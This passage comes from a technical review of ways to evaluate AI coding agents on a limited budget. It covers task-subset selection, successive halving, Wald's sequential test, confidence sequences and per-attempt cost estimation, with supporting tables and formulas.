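| One at a time | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One at a time, within a scaffold | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Each new agent by date | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents of one scaffold | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

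The last two columns are optimistic because they use whichever method turned out best on each benchmark. But in both pairs of columns, rankings stay accurate when the agents or scaffolds are new, while score predictions get much worse. On the web-navigation suite Mind2Web, R² was negative for unseen scaffolds although rho stayed above 0.90.

Ndzomga's explanation is that a new scaffold mostly shifts or stretches the relation between subset score and full score. Suppose past agents scored 20 points higher on the full benchmark than on the subset, but agents in a new scaffold score only 10 points higher. Predictions based on the past agents are then 10 points too high for every agent in the new scaffold, but the order of those agents is still correct. A ranking that mixes scaffolds can still be wrong. An old-scaffold agent with 45 percent on the subset would score 65 percent on the full benchmark,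 while a new-scaffold agent with 50 percent on the subset would score only 60 percent.

The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks on the seven benchmarks where it was usable. Here is how its rankings compare with those from equally large subsets chosen in other ways, averaged over the five tests:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kept | Rho, filter | Rho, average random draw | Rho, worst random draw | Rho, greedy selection |
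|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 | 0.988 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.881 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 | 0.886 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 | 0.869 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.927 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 | 0.834 |
| Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 | 0.612 |
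| SciCode | 65 | 4 | 0.736 | 0.364 | −0.189 | 0.753 |

For repository repair, the filter has only a small advantage over random choice. On Verified Mini, the filter reached 0.920 and random draws averaged 0.903, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between random draws (0.026). On Terminal-Bench, the two tied. The filter helped far more on CORE-Bench, TAU-bench and Mind2Web.

The 0.695 on Verified Mini exaggerates the risk of a bad draw, which is Ndzomga's main argument against random subsets. It is the lowest of 100 draws in any of the five tests, and a test on a random fifth of Mini's 28 agents ranks only five or six of them.

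Most of the filter's benefit comes from leaving out the hardest tasks. Choosing only the hardest tasks gave an average rho of 0.638, because a task that every agent fails can't be used to rank them. Choosing the easiest tasks worked about as well as the filter on Verified Mini (0.922), where 95 percent of those tasks were also in the filter's band. On USACO, only 14 percent of the easiest tasks were in the band, and choosing them gave 0.861.

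The filter also suits paired comparisons. Two agents chosen at random from the past agents disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is now the task pass rate. This probability is 42 to 50 percent inside the band, but only 10 percent for a task that one agent in twenty solved. Since a paired test uses only the tasks on which the two agents disagree, most of the attempts the filter removes would not have affected the result.

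### Greedy selection and small results matrices

Greedy selection, an alternative to a fixed band, starts with no tasks and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction of past agents' scores. It was the best method on Terminal-Bench, with 101 agents, and the worst in the table on Mind2Web, with 22.

The reason is overfitting. If 22 agents ran 300 tasks whose outcomes were pure chance, the highest correlation between any one task's results and the agents' scores would typically be almost 0.6. With 101 agents and 89 tasks, it would be only about 0.25. Searching through many tasks with results from few agents therefore finds many coincidental correlations, which don't recur with new agents. The 30-to-70 rule uses only each task's pass rate, so it is less prone to overfitting.

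The rule fails on SciCode, where the tasks are so hard that only four of 65 fall within the band, too few to rank two dozen agents well. If fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify, Ndzomga suggests widening the band to 25–75 percent and then to 15–85. A cautious evaluator could start with a wide band anyway. Across the other seven benchmarks, a band of 10–90 percent gave a rho of about 0.98 and removed about 30 percent of the tasks, compared with 0.95 and 60 percent for the standard band.

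### Ten agents to start with, and a band that moves

Pass rates have to come from agents that ran the full benchmark. Ndzomga gives a minimum of five to ten agents and recommends about fifteen for a stable selection. With ten agents, a task that half of all agents would solve has an 11 percent chance of falling outside the band, and a task that only 15 percent would solve has an 18 percent chance of falling inside it.

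Few people can justify paying for those runs themselves. Ten full runs of Verified Mini at the median price of $163 cost $1,630. The filter saves about $95 per agent if the remaining tasks cost as much as the dropped ones, so recovering the outlay takes about 17 more agents. The method makes sense when someone has already published results task by task, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Terminal-Bench do. Ndzomga asks the maintainers of other benchmarks to publish the same data in a single flat file.

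Tasks selected from past results also become less useful as agents improve. When Ndzomga tested each new Terminal-Bench agent on tasks chosen using earlier agents' results, rho was still 0.975, but the data covered only three and a half months. An agent like GPT-5.6 Luna, which solves 79 percent of version 2.1, probably solves nearly every task that half of the 2025 agents solved, so those tasks would barely separate it from its rivals.

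Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full set of tasks to check the ranking, and selecting new tasks if rho falls below 0.75 or agents suddenly improve. An evaluator can also calculate pass rates only from agents about as strong as the one under test. The selected tasks are then closer to ones that agent has a 50% chance of passing, but the pass rates are noisier.

### Predicting success from the model, the scaffold and the task

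A results matrix has no data on a task that no agent has tried. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of such tasks from the tasks themselves. They had one language model grade each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it takes, and another turn the text into a list of numbers. Both models had access to the problem description and the developers' solution, and the grader also used the tests and the repository. The researchers then fitted a regression to relate these features to the difficulty of tasks that agents had already run.

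They also split an agent's ability into a part for the language model, θₘ, and a part for the scaffold, θₛ:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)).

Because of this split, a leaderboard entry for one combination of model and scaffold helps predict results for others. If the matrix contains model X in scaffold 1 and model Y in scaffold 2, the formula can predict X's results in scaffold 2.

Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the probability that a success gets a higher prediction than a failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The upper bound comes from a version that was also fitted to the held-out results.

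| What was new | Benchmark | Simple average | Prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Combinations of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Combinations of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
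| The whole benchmark | GSO (making programs faster) | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

For new combinations of model and scaffold, the predictions are almost as good as they can be. But both the model and the scaffold must already be in the data, so the method can't predict anything for newly released models, which many people want to evaluate. Adding the model's ability to the scaffold's may also stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

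Predictions for a whole new benchmark are rough, but a team with a private suite and no past results could still use them to stratify its tasks by difficulty.

Ge and colleagues also tried adaptive testing, which uses the results so far to pick the most informative next task. They tested 30 combinations of model and scaffold on Verified, starting from the ability predicted by the formula. Before any task was run, that prediction was off by an average of 0.79 units, about the same error as random selection had after ten tasks. An error of that size turns a true 60 percent chance of success into a predicted 40 or 77 percent. By roughly 40 tasks, adaptive and random selection were equally accurate.

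Adaptive testing is therefore useful for a quick look with 10 or 20 tasks, but not for a 50-task evaluation. It also gives each agent different tasks, so the evaluator loses the advantage of a paired comparison.

### DeltaSelect: choosing tasks to test one change

DeltaSelect, Conn's method for testing one change to an agent, looks for tasks on which a single attempt is informative. The pass rate alone can't identify these tasks. A task with an erratic test passes Ndzomga's filter but should do badly under DeltaSelect.

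Conn used 22,417 attempts on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, covering 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort with up to four attempts at each task. For each task, Conn picked one attempt at random from every combination and correlated the results with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. After repeating this 10,000 times, Conn ranked the tasks by the fifth percentile of their correlations. The median task reached only 0.32 on this measure. Just 22 tasks reached 0.50, which Conn uses as a descriptive mark and not a cutoff, and two exceeded 0.70.

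DeltaSelect gives partial credit by recording the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that the agent's code passes. This raised the number of tasks that reached the 0.50 mark from 11 to 22. When Conn included the pass-to-pass tests in the fraction, 15 tasks reached the mark. None reached it when the fraction covered only pass-to-pass tests, probably because agents seldom break old behaviour.

The fraction of tests passed does not measure how much of the work is done, because tests overlap and differ in difficulty. Code can pass nine tests out of ten and still contain the reported bug. A change that raised the share of tests passed on every task from half to nine tenths would look like great progress without solving any task. Conn therefore reports the ordinary pass/fail results beside the partial scores.

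Half the tests passed can be a good result on one task and a poor one on another. DeltaSelect fits a straight line for each task that converts the fraction x into an estimated full-benchmark score, and it gives more weight to tasks whose line fits past results closely. Weights are proportional to one over the variance of the line's errors. An invented example with two tasks:

| Task | Fitted line | Typical error of the line | Weight | Fraction passed | Estimated score |
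|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 60x | 10 points | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 25 + 50x | 20 points | 0.2 | 0.8 | 65% |

The combined score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 65, or 45 percent.

Finally, DeltaSelect goes down the ranking and takes every task that still fits the budget. With a budget of $0.65 to run GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, based on prices in the DeepSWE data, it took the top seven tasks. None of the next 17 fit into the remaining 5.6 cents, so it added the task ranked 25th. This rule is easy to check but can spend money on weak or redundant tasks.

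Conn illustrates the savings with two agents that differ by 20.3 points on full DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort and Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort. Their recorded attempts cost $3,064. Running the nine highest-ranked tasks once with each agent would cost $113 and give a projected p-value of 0.047. Because that projection is only just below 0.05, a real run would give a significant result about half the time. Running each of the 109 tasks with complete data once would cost $741 and give a significant result a little over 80 percent of the time.

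Two other weaknesses matter more for a developer. First, Conn used the same data to choose the tasks and to estimate the savings, and didn't compare the ranking with a random set of tasks that cost the same to run. Second, the ranking places tasks higher if they separate strong models from weak ones, but a new instruction for a single model may affect results on quite different tasks.

### What $27.86 bought

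Conn then used eight selected tasks to improve the skills and instructions in Agent Layer, an open-source tool for coordinating coding agents. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Conn ran 13 evaluations of ten configurations for a total of $27.86 and read the transcripts to decide what to change next.

| Configuration | Calibrated score | Cost of the eight tasks |
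|---|---|---|
| Luna, low effort, nothing added | 20.4% | $0.32 |
| Luna, low effort, initial skills | 36.5% | $4.18 |
| Luna, low effort, adopted skills | 42.4% | $1.75 |
| Luna, medium effort, nothing added | 45.5% | $1.34 |

Cost fell by 58.1 percent between the initial and the adopted skills, and it fell on all eight tasks. If neither version were cheaper, the probability that all eight differences would point the same way is 2/2⁸, or 0.008. Other configurations were also compared with the initial version, and a Bonferroni correction for all nine comparisons would raise that p-value to 0.07. The saving is still believable because the number of model calls also fell, from 55 to 37, and the cost was already down to $2.64 in the second evaluation.

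The score rose by 5.9 points with a standard error of 5.9 points (p = 0.326). The 95 percent interval runs from about −6 to 18 points, so the new version could be clearly better or somewhat worse. Conn had only one attempt per task for each version, so the interval uses run-to-run variation from published runs of Luna at medium effort in a different scaffold.

The last row of the table shows that Luna at medium effort without any added skills scored higher than the adopted version and cost less. This is awkward for the project, though Conn replies that skills are also meant to make an agent work in a particular way. For a developer who only wants a better score for the money, the most useful result is that changing one setting did as well as ten configurations of instructions.

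The calibrated scores didn't carry over between scaffolds either. For bare Luna at low effort, the published DeepSWE attempts implied a score of −0.5 percent on these tasks, while the run in Codex gave 20.4 percent. At medium effort, the figures were 19.4 and 45.5 percent. The negative score is possible because DeltaSelect's linear fits can go below zero. A developer can use published data to choose tasks but has to measure the baseline score again.

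### Tuning again and again on the same tasks

Each time a developer picks the better of two versions on a fixed suite, part of the measured gain is luck. Suppose ten versions of an agent are equally good, and each runs once on the same 50 tasks. With the within-task variance of 0.06 assumed earlier, run-to-run variation gives each score a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 5 points above the true rate on average. With eight tasks and pass/fail grading, it will score about 13 points above. Scoring the winner on a new run removes this bias.

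Rerunning the same tasks can't show whether a change helps only on those tasks. Half of Verified Mini's tasks come from Sphinx, so an instruction that helps the agent solve another 10 percent of Sphinx tasks and changes nothing else would add 5 points on Mini but only 0.9 on Verified. The risk is greater when the developer reads the transcripts and fixes the failures in them, as Conn did. Conn warns that repeated development on one set can specialise an agent to that set's repositories and graders.

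In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the bias for prompts. Two automatic tuners searched for better prompts for 11 language models on maths and law questions, at four budgets. The researchers then scored the surviving prompts on a separate pool of questions and compared ways of reporting the result. Reporting the best prompt's score on the whole pool overstated the study's reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on subject and tuner. That score correctly showed in only 109 of 176 cases whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

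Those figures probably overstate the bias. The reference value is close to a plain average over all the surviving prompts, and the best prompt can really be better than that average. A fairer reference is the score of a prompt chosen on one half of the pool and scored on the other half, averaged over ten such splits. The best prompt's score on the whole pool was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this. Scores on a suite of eight or 50 coding tasks are much noisier, so the bias there is likely to be larger.

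The remedy is to set aside a second random sample of tasks before development starts and run only the original and final versions on it. At the average cost per task in Conn's case study, running both versions on 50 fresh tasks would have cost about $37, more than all 13 evaluations together. If the versions disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, the developer could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. A developer should therefore use this sample once, at the end, mainly to catch an improvement that disappears or becomes a loss on new tasks. If the developer keeps adjusting the agent after seeing the result, those 50 tasks become part of the tuning set.

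## How should a fixed budget be spread over several candidate agents?

If a developer has $400 to evaluate eight candidate agents, testing all eight briefly, dropping the weaker half and spending the remaining money on the other four is often better than spending $50 on each. In a replay of published results, this method found a competitive agent for less than half the cost of using random task samples. Stopping a test once the answer is clear can also save money, but it requires statistical limits designed for repeated checking.

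### Successive halving

Karnin and colleagues proposed the method, called successive halving, in 2013. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to choosing settings for machine-learning models. With n candidates, there are log₂ n rounds, rounded up, and each round gets an equal share of the budget B. If m agents are left, each may spend

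B / (m × ⌈log₂ n⌉).

After each round, the evaluator ranks the agents by all their results so far and drops the lower half. Eight agents take three rounds, so $400 gives $133 per round. If an attempt costs $1, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Agents left | Money per agent | New tasks per agent | Tasks per agent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $16.67 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | $33.33 | 33 | 49 |
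| 3 | 2 | $66.67 | 66 | 115 |

The two finalists run on 115 tasks each, compared with 50 under an equal split. If their results differ on a fifth of the tasks, the larger sample reduces the minimum detectable difference between them from 16 to 11 points.

The drawback is that the first round can eliminate the best agent. Suppose that agent solves 10 percentage points more tasks than each of seven equally good rivals, and its result differs from each rival's on a fifth of the tasks. After 16 tasks, it falls in the lower half and is eliminated about 12 percent of the time. At $3 per attempt, the first round would have only five tasks, and the risk would be about 25 percent.

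Jamieson and Talwalkar's worst-case guarantees favour halving only when there are many candidates. Suppose only one rival is close to the best agent, and each of the two must run T tasks before we can tell them apart. An equal split must then give all n agents T tasks, or nT in total. Halving is guaranteed to succeed with about 4⌈log₂ n⌉ × T tasks. For eight agents that is 12T, more than the 8T for an equal split, but for a hundred agents it is 28T, compared with 100T. Halving often succeeds with fewer tasks than the guarantee requires, so it can still be worthwhile with eight candidates, especially if several are clearly weak.

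*Valid Best-Model Identification* describes an alternative that never drops an agent for good. At each step, *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) tests the agent with the highest value of

estimated success rate + √(a / tasks run so far),

where a is a constant that the evaluator chooses. The second term is large for agents with few results, so an agent with an unlucky start can get another chance.

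### Equal money or equal tasks?

If agents differ in price, splitting the money equally buys far more attempts for some than for others. In the first round above, $16.67 pays for 83 attempts at 20 cents each but only five at $3. Running every surviving agent on the same tasks spends more of the budget on the expensive ones, but it allows paired comparisons.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, measured how much shared tasks help. They used a language model to generate 80 scaffolds per run, then replayed the results as if most scaffolds had answered only 60 of 300 questions. The next table shows how often scaffolds whose full scores differed by at most 3 points were ranked correctly.

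| Choice of questions | Same for all scaffolds | Different for each scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| Chosen for being informative | 73.2% | 67.4% |

Sharing helped most when the questions were informative, with some scaffolds getting them right and others not. The full method uses a shared set of such questions while generating scaffolds. It then applies successive halving to the finished candidates, running only the attempts that are still missing. It used about half as many attempts as full evaluation, and the chosen scaffolds did better on average in most settings. The four benchmarks tested question answering, fact checking and instruction following, so the savings for coding agents could differ.

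### Choosing among 34 runs on Verified Mini

Srinivasan and Menzies provide the most direct evidence for coding agents. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for 34 runs on 48 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini to simulate buying one recorded attempt at a time. All the attempts together would cost $5,400. Their version of successive halving gives each surviving run the same amount of money.

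In the replay, the buyer also limits what the chosen agent may cost to run on the whole benchmark. A choice counts as correct if the agent is within this limit and its success rate doesn't differ significantly from that of the best affordable agent in the paired test, after correction for multiple comparisons. Srinivasan and Menzies used three cost limits, the highest of which admitted every run, and measured how much a method had to spend before 80 percent of its choices were correct.

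Halving reached this target at $354, or 6.6 percent of the full cost, while running every agent on the same random tasks took $756. The last two columns of the table are for halving with a larger budget, a quarter of the full cost. They show how often halving chose the best affordable agent, and how far its affordable choices scored below that agent on average.

| Benchmark | Halving | Random tasks | Tasks of medium difficulty | Exact best chosen | Mean shortfall |
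|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $354 | $756 | $655 | 60.5% | 1.4 points |
| USACO | $73 | $73 | $83 | 91.3% | 0.5 |
| SciCode | $25 | $25 | $25 | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| CORE-Bench | $744 | $1,292 | $1,529 | 58.3% | 3.2 |
| GAIA | $1,172 | not reached | $4,175 | 79.3% | 0.8 |
| TAU-bench Airline | $156 | $235 | $219 | 58.0% | 2.5 |
| AssistantBench | $82 | $201 | $159 | 74.8% | 0.8 |

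The target is lenient where a benchmark can't distinguish many of the agents. On SciCode, no pair of runs differs significantly after correction, so choosing any affordable agent counts as correct, and several methods reached the target at the smallest budget tested. On Verified Mini, a buyer willing to pay the leader's $170.78 could choose any of five runs and still meet the target, including the $34.16 run that scored 14.6 points lower. Meeting the target therefore shows that a method avoids clearly bad choices. The last two columns show how good the choices were. A shortfall of 1.4 points is less than one task out of 48, which most buyers could accept. But even with about $1,350, halving missed the best agent in two out of five choices.

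The $354 was also too little to test every agent properly. Under the standard formula, 34 runs take six rounds, which leaves $1.73 per run in the first round, but the average attempt cost $3.31. Srinivasan and Menzies warn that at tight budgets their version can eliminate a run before it has produced any results, which mainly hurts expensive agents. Someone who suspects that an expensive agent is the best should first test every candidate on a minimum number of tasks.

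These results assume that the buyer knows the cost of each attempt in advance and can skip any that would exceed the budget, but in practice the cost is known only afterwards. When the buyer didn't know costs in advance and a missing recommendation counted as a failure, halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks. Overspending was small. On Verified Mini, with a budget of about $540, every trial went over, by an average of $3.04.

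More complicated methods didn't do consistently better. One that weighed each agent's observed success rate and cost needed $379 on Verified Mini, compared with $354 for halving. Another that learned from features such as the model family and bought complete runs needed $942. Halving is a good default for a long list of candidates because it is simple and rarely much worse than the alternatives.

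The winner's score on the tasks used to choose it is too high on average, as with repeated tuning. For example, on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, one way of organising an agent's work led by 3.75 points on the first set of tasks, but the lead disappeared on separate confirmation tasks (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*).

### What repeated checking does to a test

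Halving saves money by dropping candidates. Ending a comparison early also saves money, but checking an ordinary test after every task and stopping when it becomes significant gives too many false alarms. The table gives the chance that the exact McNemar test, which is based on the tasks that only one agent solves, wrongly finds a difference between two equally good agents.

| Discordant tasks so far | One test at this point | A test after every discordant task |
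|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| 20 | 4.1% | 10.7% |

If the agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks, it takes about 100 tasks to get 20 discordant ones. By then, repeated checking has raised the false-alarm rate from 4.1 to 10.7 percent, because each check is another opportunity to stop on a chance lead that would have disappeared with more tasks. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that with no limit on the number of tasks, the probability of a false alarm approaches 100 percent.

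The same problem affects anyone who extends a partial run until the result is clear. Huang says the error rates from replaying SWE-bench results apply to fixed budgets, not to this kind of stopping.

Srinivasan and Menzies tried stopping the search on Verified Mini when little seemed left to gain, that is, once no candidate's predicted improvement exceeded about 3 points. This reduced budget use by 16.1 percentage points, but the share of correct choices fell from 75.6 to 61.4 percent.

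### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald designed a test that allows a check after every attempt. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to an agent that used to pass 90 percent of its tasks and may have dropped to 80 percent. The evaluator keeps a running total and updates it after each attempt by the logarithm of

(probability of this outcome at 80 percent) / (probability of this outcome at 90 percent).

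A success therefore adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, and a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. Let α be the accepted risk of a false alarm, here 5 percent, and β the accepted risk of missing a real decline, here 10 percent. The test stops when the total reaches one of two limits:

- ln((1 − β)/α) = 2.89 or more: the agent has got worse
- ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.25 or less: the agent is still fine.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass the agent, and five failures in the first nine attempts are enough to fail it. No other test with the same error risks needs fewer attempts on average when the agent's true success rate is exactly 80 or 90 percent.

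*AgentAssay* reports that a fixed-size test needs 109 attempts, while Wald's test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 looks too low, because Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 attempts in both cases. A realistic saving is therefore around half. Each attempt must be on a different, randomly drawn task.

A developer comparing two versions of an agent can apply the test to the discordant tasks. Suppose a new version is worth adopting if its true win rate on those tasks is three quarters, which is a 10-point gain overall when the two versions disagree on 20 percent of tasks. The test compares this with a win rate of one half, so each win adds 0.405 to the running total and each loss subtracts 0.693. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing the gain, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56.

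| | Discordant tasks | All tasks, at 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size one-sided test | 23 | 113 |
| Wald's test, real 10-point gain (average) | 15 | 73 |
| Wald's test, no gain (average) | 9 | 47 |

The developer can therefore reject a bad prompt change early. If the new version loses the first three discordant tasks, the test ends. An 8–3 lead gives a total of 1.16, so the developer would continue.

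The developer has to choose the gain in advance, and the test tends to run longest when the true gain lies between the two hypothesized values. A sensible precaution is to set a maximum number of tasks beforehand and report the comparison as unresolved if the test reaches it.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each task, with a 95 percent probability that every interval in the series contains the true success rate. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate only at a single sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason.

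Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple construction based on Hoeffding's inequality. It divides the total error risk δ over all possible sample sizes, and after n tasks the interval extends on each side of the measured rate by

√(ln(π²n²/(3δ)) / (2n)).

With 50 tasks and δ = 0.05, the interval extends 34.7 points on either side of the observed solve rate. An agent that solved 30 of the 50 tasks would have an interval of 25 to 95 percent, compared with 46 to 72 percent for the fixed-size Wilson interval.

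Newer versions are tighter because they use more information about how the results vary. For each possible success rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on the agent's results at odds that would be fair if m were the true rate. If m is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, so the evaluator keeps only the values of m for which the gambler has less than $20. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) writes this condition as W(m) < 1/α, where W(m) is the gambler's money and α is 0.05 in this example.

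If the gambler spreads the initial dollar evenly over all possible success rates, then after k successes in n tasks

W(m) = [k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!] / [mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

For 30 successes in 50 tasks, the values of m not ruled out run from 38 to 79 percent, or about 20 points either side. Narrowing this to the Wilson interval's 13 points takes about 150 tasks with this method and 490 with the Hoeffding version. Asiaee reports larger savings in experiments that checked explanations of how neural networks work, where betting methods needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the Hoeffding version. Betting methods reduce the number of tests most when results vary little, but at a success rate of 60 percent, pass/fail results vary almost as much as they can.

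For a 50-task evaluation, a few planned checks are a better choice than unlimited ones. The evaluator divides the 5 percent error risk by the number of checks and uses a correspondingly wider Wilson interval each time. Here are the margins after 30 successes in 50 tasks:

| When the evaluator may stop | Margin on each side |
|---|---|
| Only after 50 tasks (Wilson) | 13 points |
| At either of two planned checks | 15 |
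| At any of five planned checks | 17 |
| After any task (betting) | 20 |
| After any task (Hoeffding) | 35 |

Comparing two agents also takes stronger evidence when results are checked continuously. With the same even spread of bets, an agent must win eight discordant tasks in a row to reach $20 against the hypothesis that both agents are equally good, while a single McNemar test requires six. After 20 discordant tasks, the agent needs a 17–3 split, compared with 15–5 for the McNemar test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that being free to stop at any time reduces the power to detect real differences.

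### Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

Some tools stop testing when the interval around the score is narrow, whatever the score is. The UK AI Security Institute's *optstop* tracks a 97 percent Bayesian interval for each combination of model and task type and stops once the interval is narrower than a chosen width (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). It can also stop if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. It stops more cautiously when the measured success rate is below 1 percent, because a single rare success may then matter.

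Pilditch tested *optstop* on question-answering and writing benchmarks, with about 200 items and ten attempts at each. It would have skipped 57 to 97 percent of the attempts. The resulting scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

Coding evaluations usually have fewer runs that can be skipped. At a success rate of 60 percent, running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once each still leaves a 95 percent interval 8.6 points wide, which is wider than Pilditch's target of 5 points. The tool is more useful for suites that plan many repeats per task.

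*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) includes a sequential test of code that agents wrote. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up the Python library NetworkX. For each change, the researchers timed the code before and after on randomly generated graphs. They checked a betting score after ten pairs of timings and then after every five more, and stopped when it reached 100 or after 150 pairs. Stopping early saves computing time in testing each change, but doesn't reduce the cost of running the agents.

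### Letting earlier results choose the next task

An evaluator can also use an agent's results so far to choose its next task. A plain average of the results is then biased, because the tasks are no longer a random sample. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) correct this bias with a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*.

FAQ first uses past models' results to predict the new model's chance of success on every task. It then draws the next task at random, giving higher probability to tasks with uncertain outcomes and to those that would improve the predictions most. Every task keeps some chance of selection. If the method draws task i with probability qᵢ from a benchmark of N tasks, that draw gives the estimate

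average prediction for all tasks + (result − prediction for task i) / (N × qᵢ).

Suppose an agent's predicted chance of solving a task averages 55 percent over 500 tasks. FAQ draws a task with a predicted chance of 70 percent, and the probability of selecting that task was 0.004, twice the uniform value. The difference between the result and the prediction is therefore divided by 2. If the agent solves the task, the estimate is 0.55 + 0.30/2 = 70 percent. If it fails, the estimate is 0.55 − 0.70/2 = 20 percent. The final score is the average of these estimates over all draws. Adjusting for the selection probability keeps the score unbiased even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions widen the interval.

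Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 2,200 newer language models, using the results of 2,200 older ones as history. FAQ matched the precision of random sampling with a fifth to a quarter of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions gave as narrow an interval as about 7,500 random ones. The intervals contained the true score close to 95 percent of the time. When FAQ had no past results for a benchmark and had to use information from another one, the effective sample size rose by at most a third.

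FAQ has not been tried on coding agents. Wu and colleagues call agent benchmarks natural targets but say that tests on a comparable scale would need much more infrastructure. Their smallest main budget was about 240 questions, which is almost half the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and FAQ's interval relies on a large-sample approximation. Coding benchmarks also have far fewer past agents to learn from. A fivefold saving on a 50-task evaluation is therefore unlikely.

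FAQ's interval also requires a budget fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar combined similar predictions with confidence sequences, which let the evaluator stop at any time. In their simulations with 500 questions, no rule for choosing the next question was always best, and drawing questions at random often did about as well as the adaptive rules.

*CELEUS* (2026) also allows stopping at any time and needed 54 to 62 percent fewer evaluated samples than other methods. However, its selection rules use the model's outputs for the whole benchmark, so it saves on grading but not on running the model. It would save very little for coding agents, because running them is expensive and grading their work with tests is almost free.

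*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) applies adaptive selection to coding agents without such guarantees. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, it always chooses the task that item response theory rates as most informative. Because this choice isn't random, an evaluator can't use FAQ's correction, which relies on selection probabilities. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, a similar approach had no advantage over random selection once each agent ran about 40 tasks, so a developer who can afford that many per agent would do better to run all the candidates on one shared random sample.

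## How can the cost of running an agent be estimated from a small sample?

An evaluator can estimate the cost of a full benchmark by running the agent on a random sample of tasks, averaging the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, and multiplying by the number of tasks in the benchmark. The estimate is often imprecise because a few long attempts can account for much of the total cost. If the average over 50 tasks is $3.26, the true average could plausibly be from $2.30 to $4.62.

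### Pricing one attempt

Providers typically charge different prices for fresh input, for text they store in a cache, for text they read back from the cache, and for output, which includes the model's hidden reasoning. Srinivasan and Menzies compute the cost of a model call as

cost = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O,

where I is the total number of input tokens, R the number read from the cache, W the number written to it and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of one token of that type.

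Take again an attempt of 40 turns that sends 1.64 million input tokens, with 2,000 new ones in each turn. Suppose the provider caches all new text and the model writes 500 tokens per turn. At the August 2026 prices that Conn lists for GPT-5.6 Luna, the attempt costs 7.5 cents:

| Token type | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 0 | $0.20 | $0.000 |
| Cache write | 80,000 | $0.25 | $0.020 |
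| Cache read | 1,560,000 | $0.02 | $0.031 |
| Output | 20,000 | $1.20 | $0.024 |
| Total | | | $0.075 |

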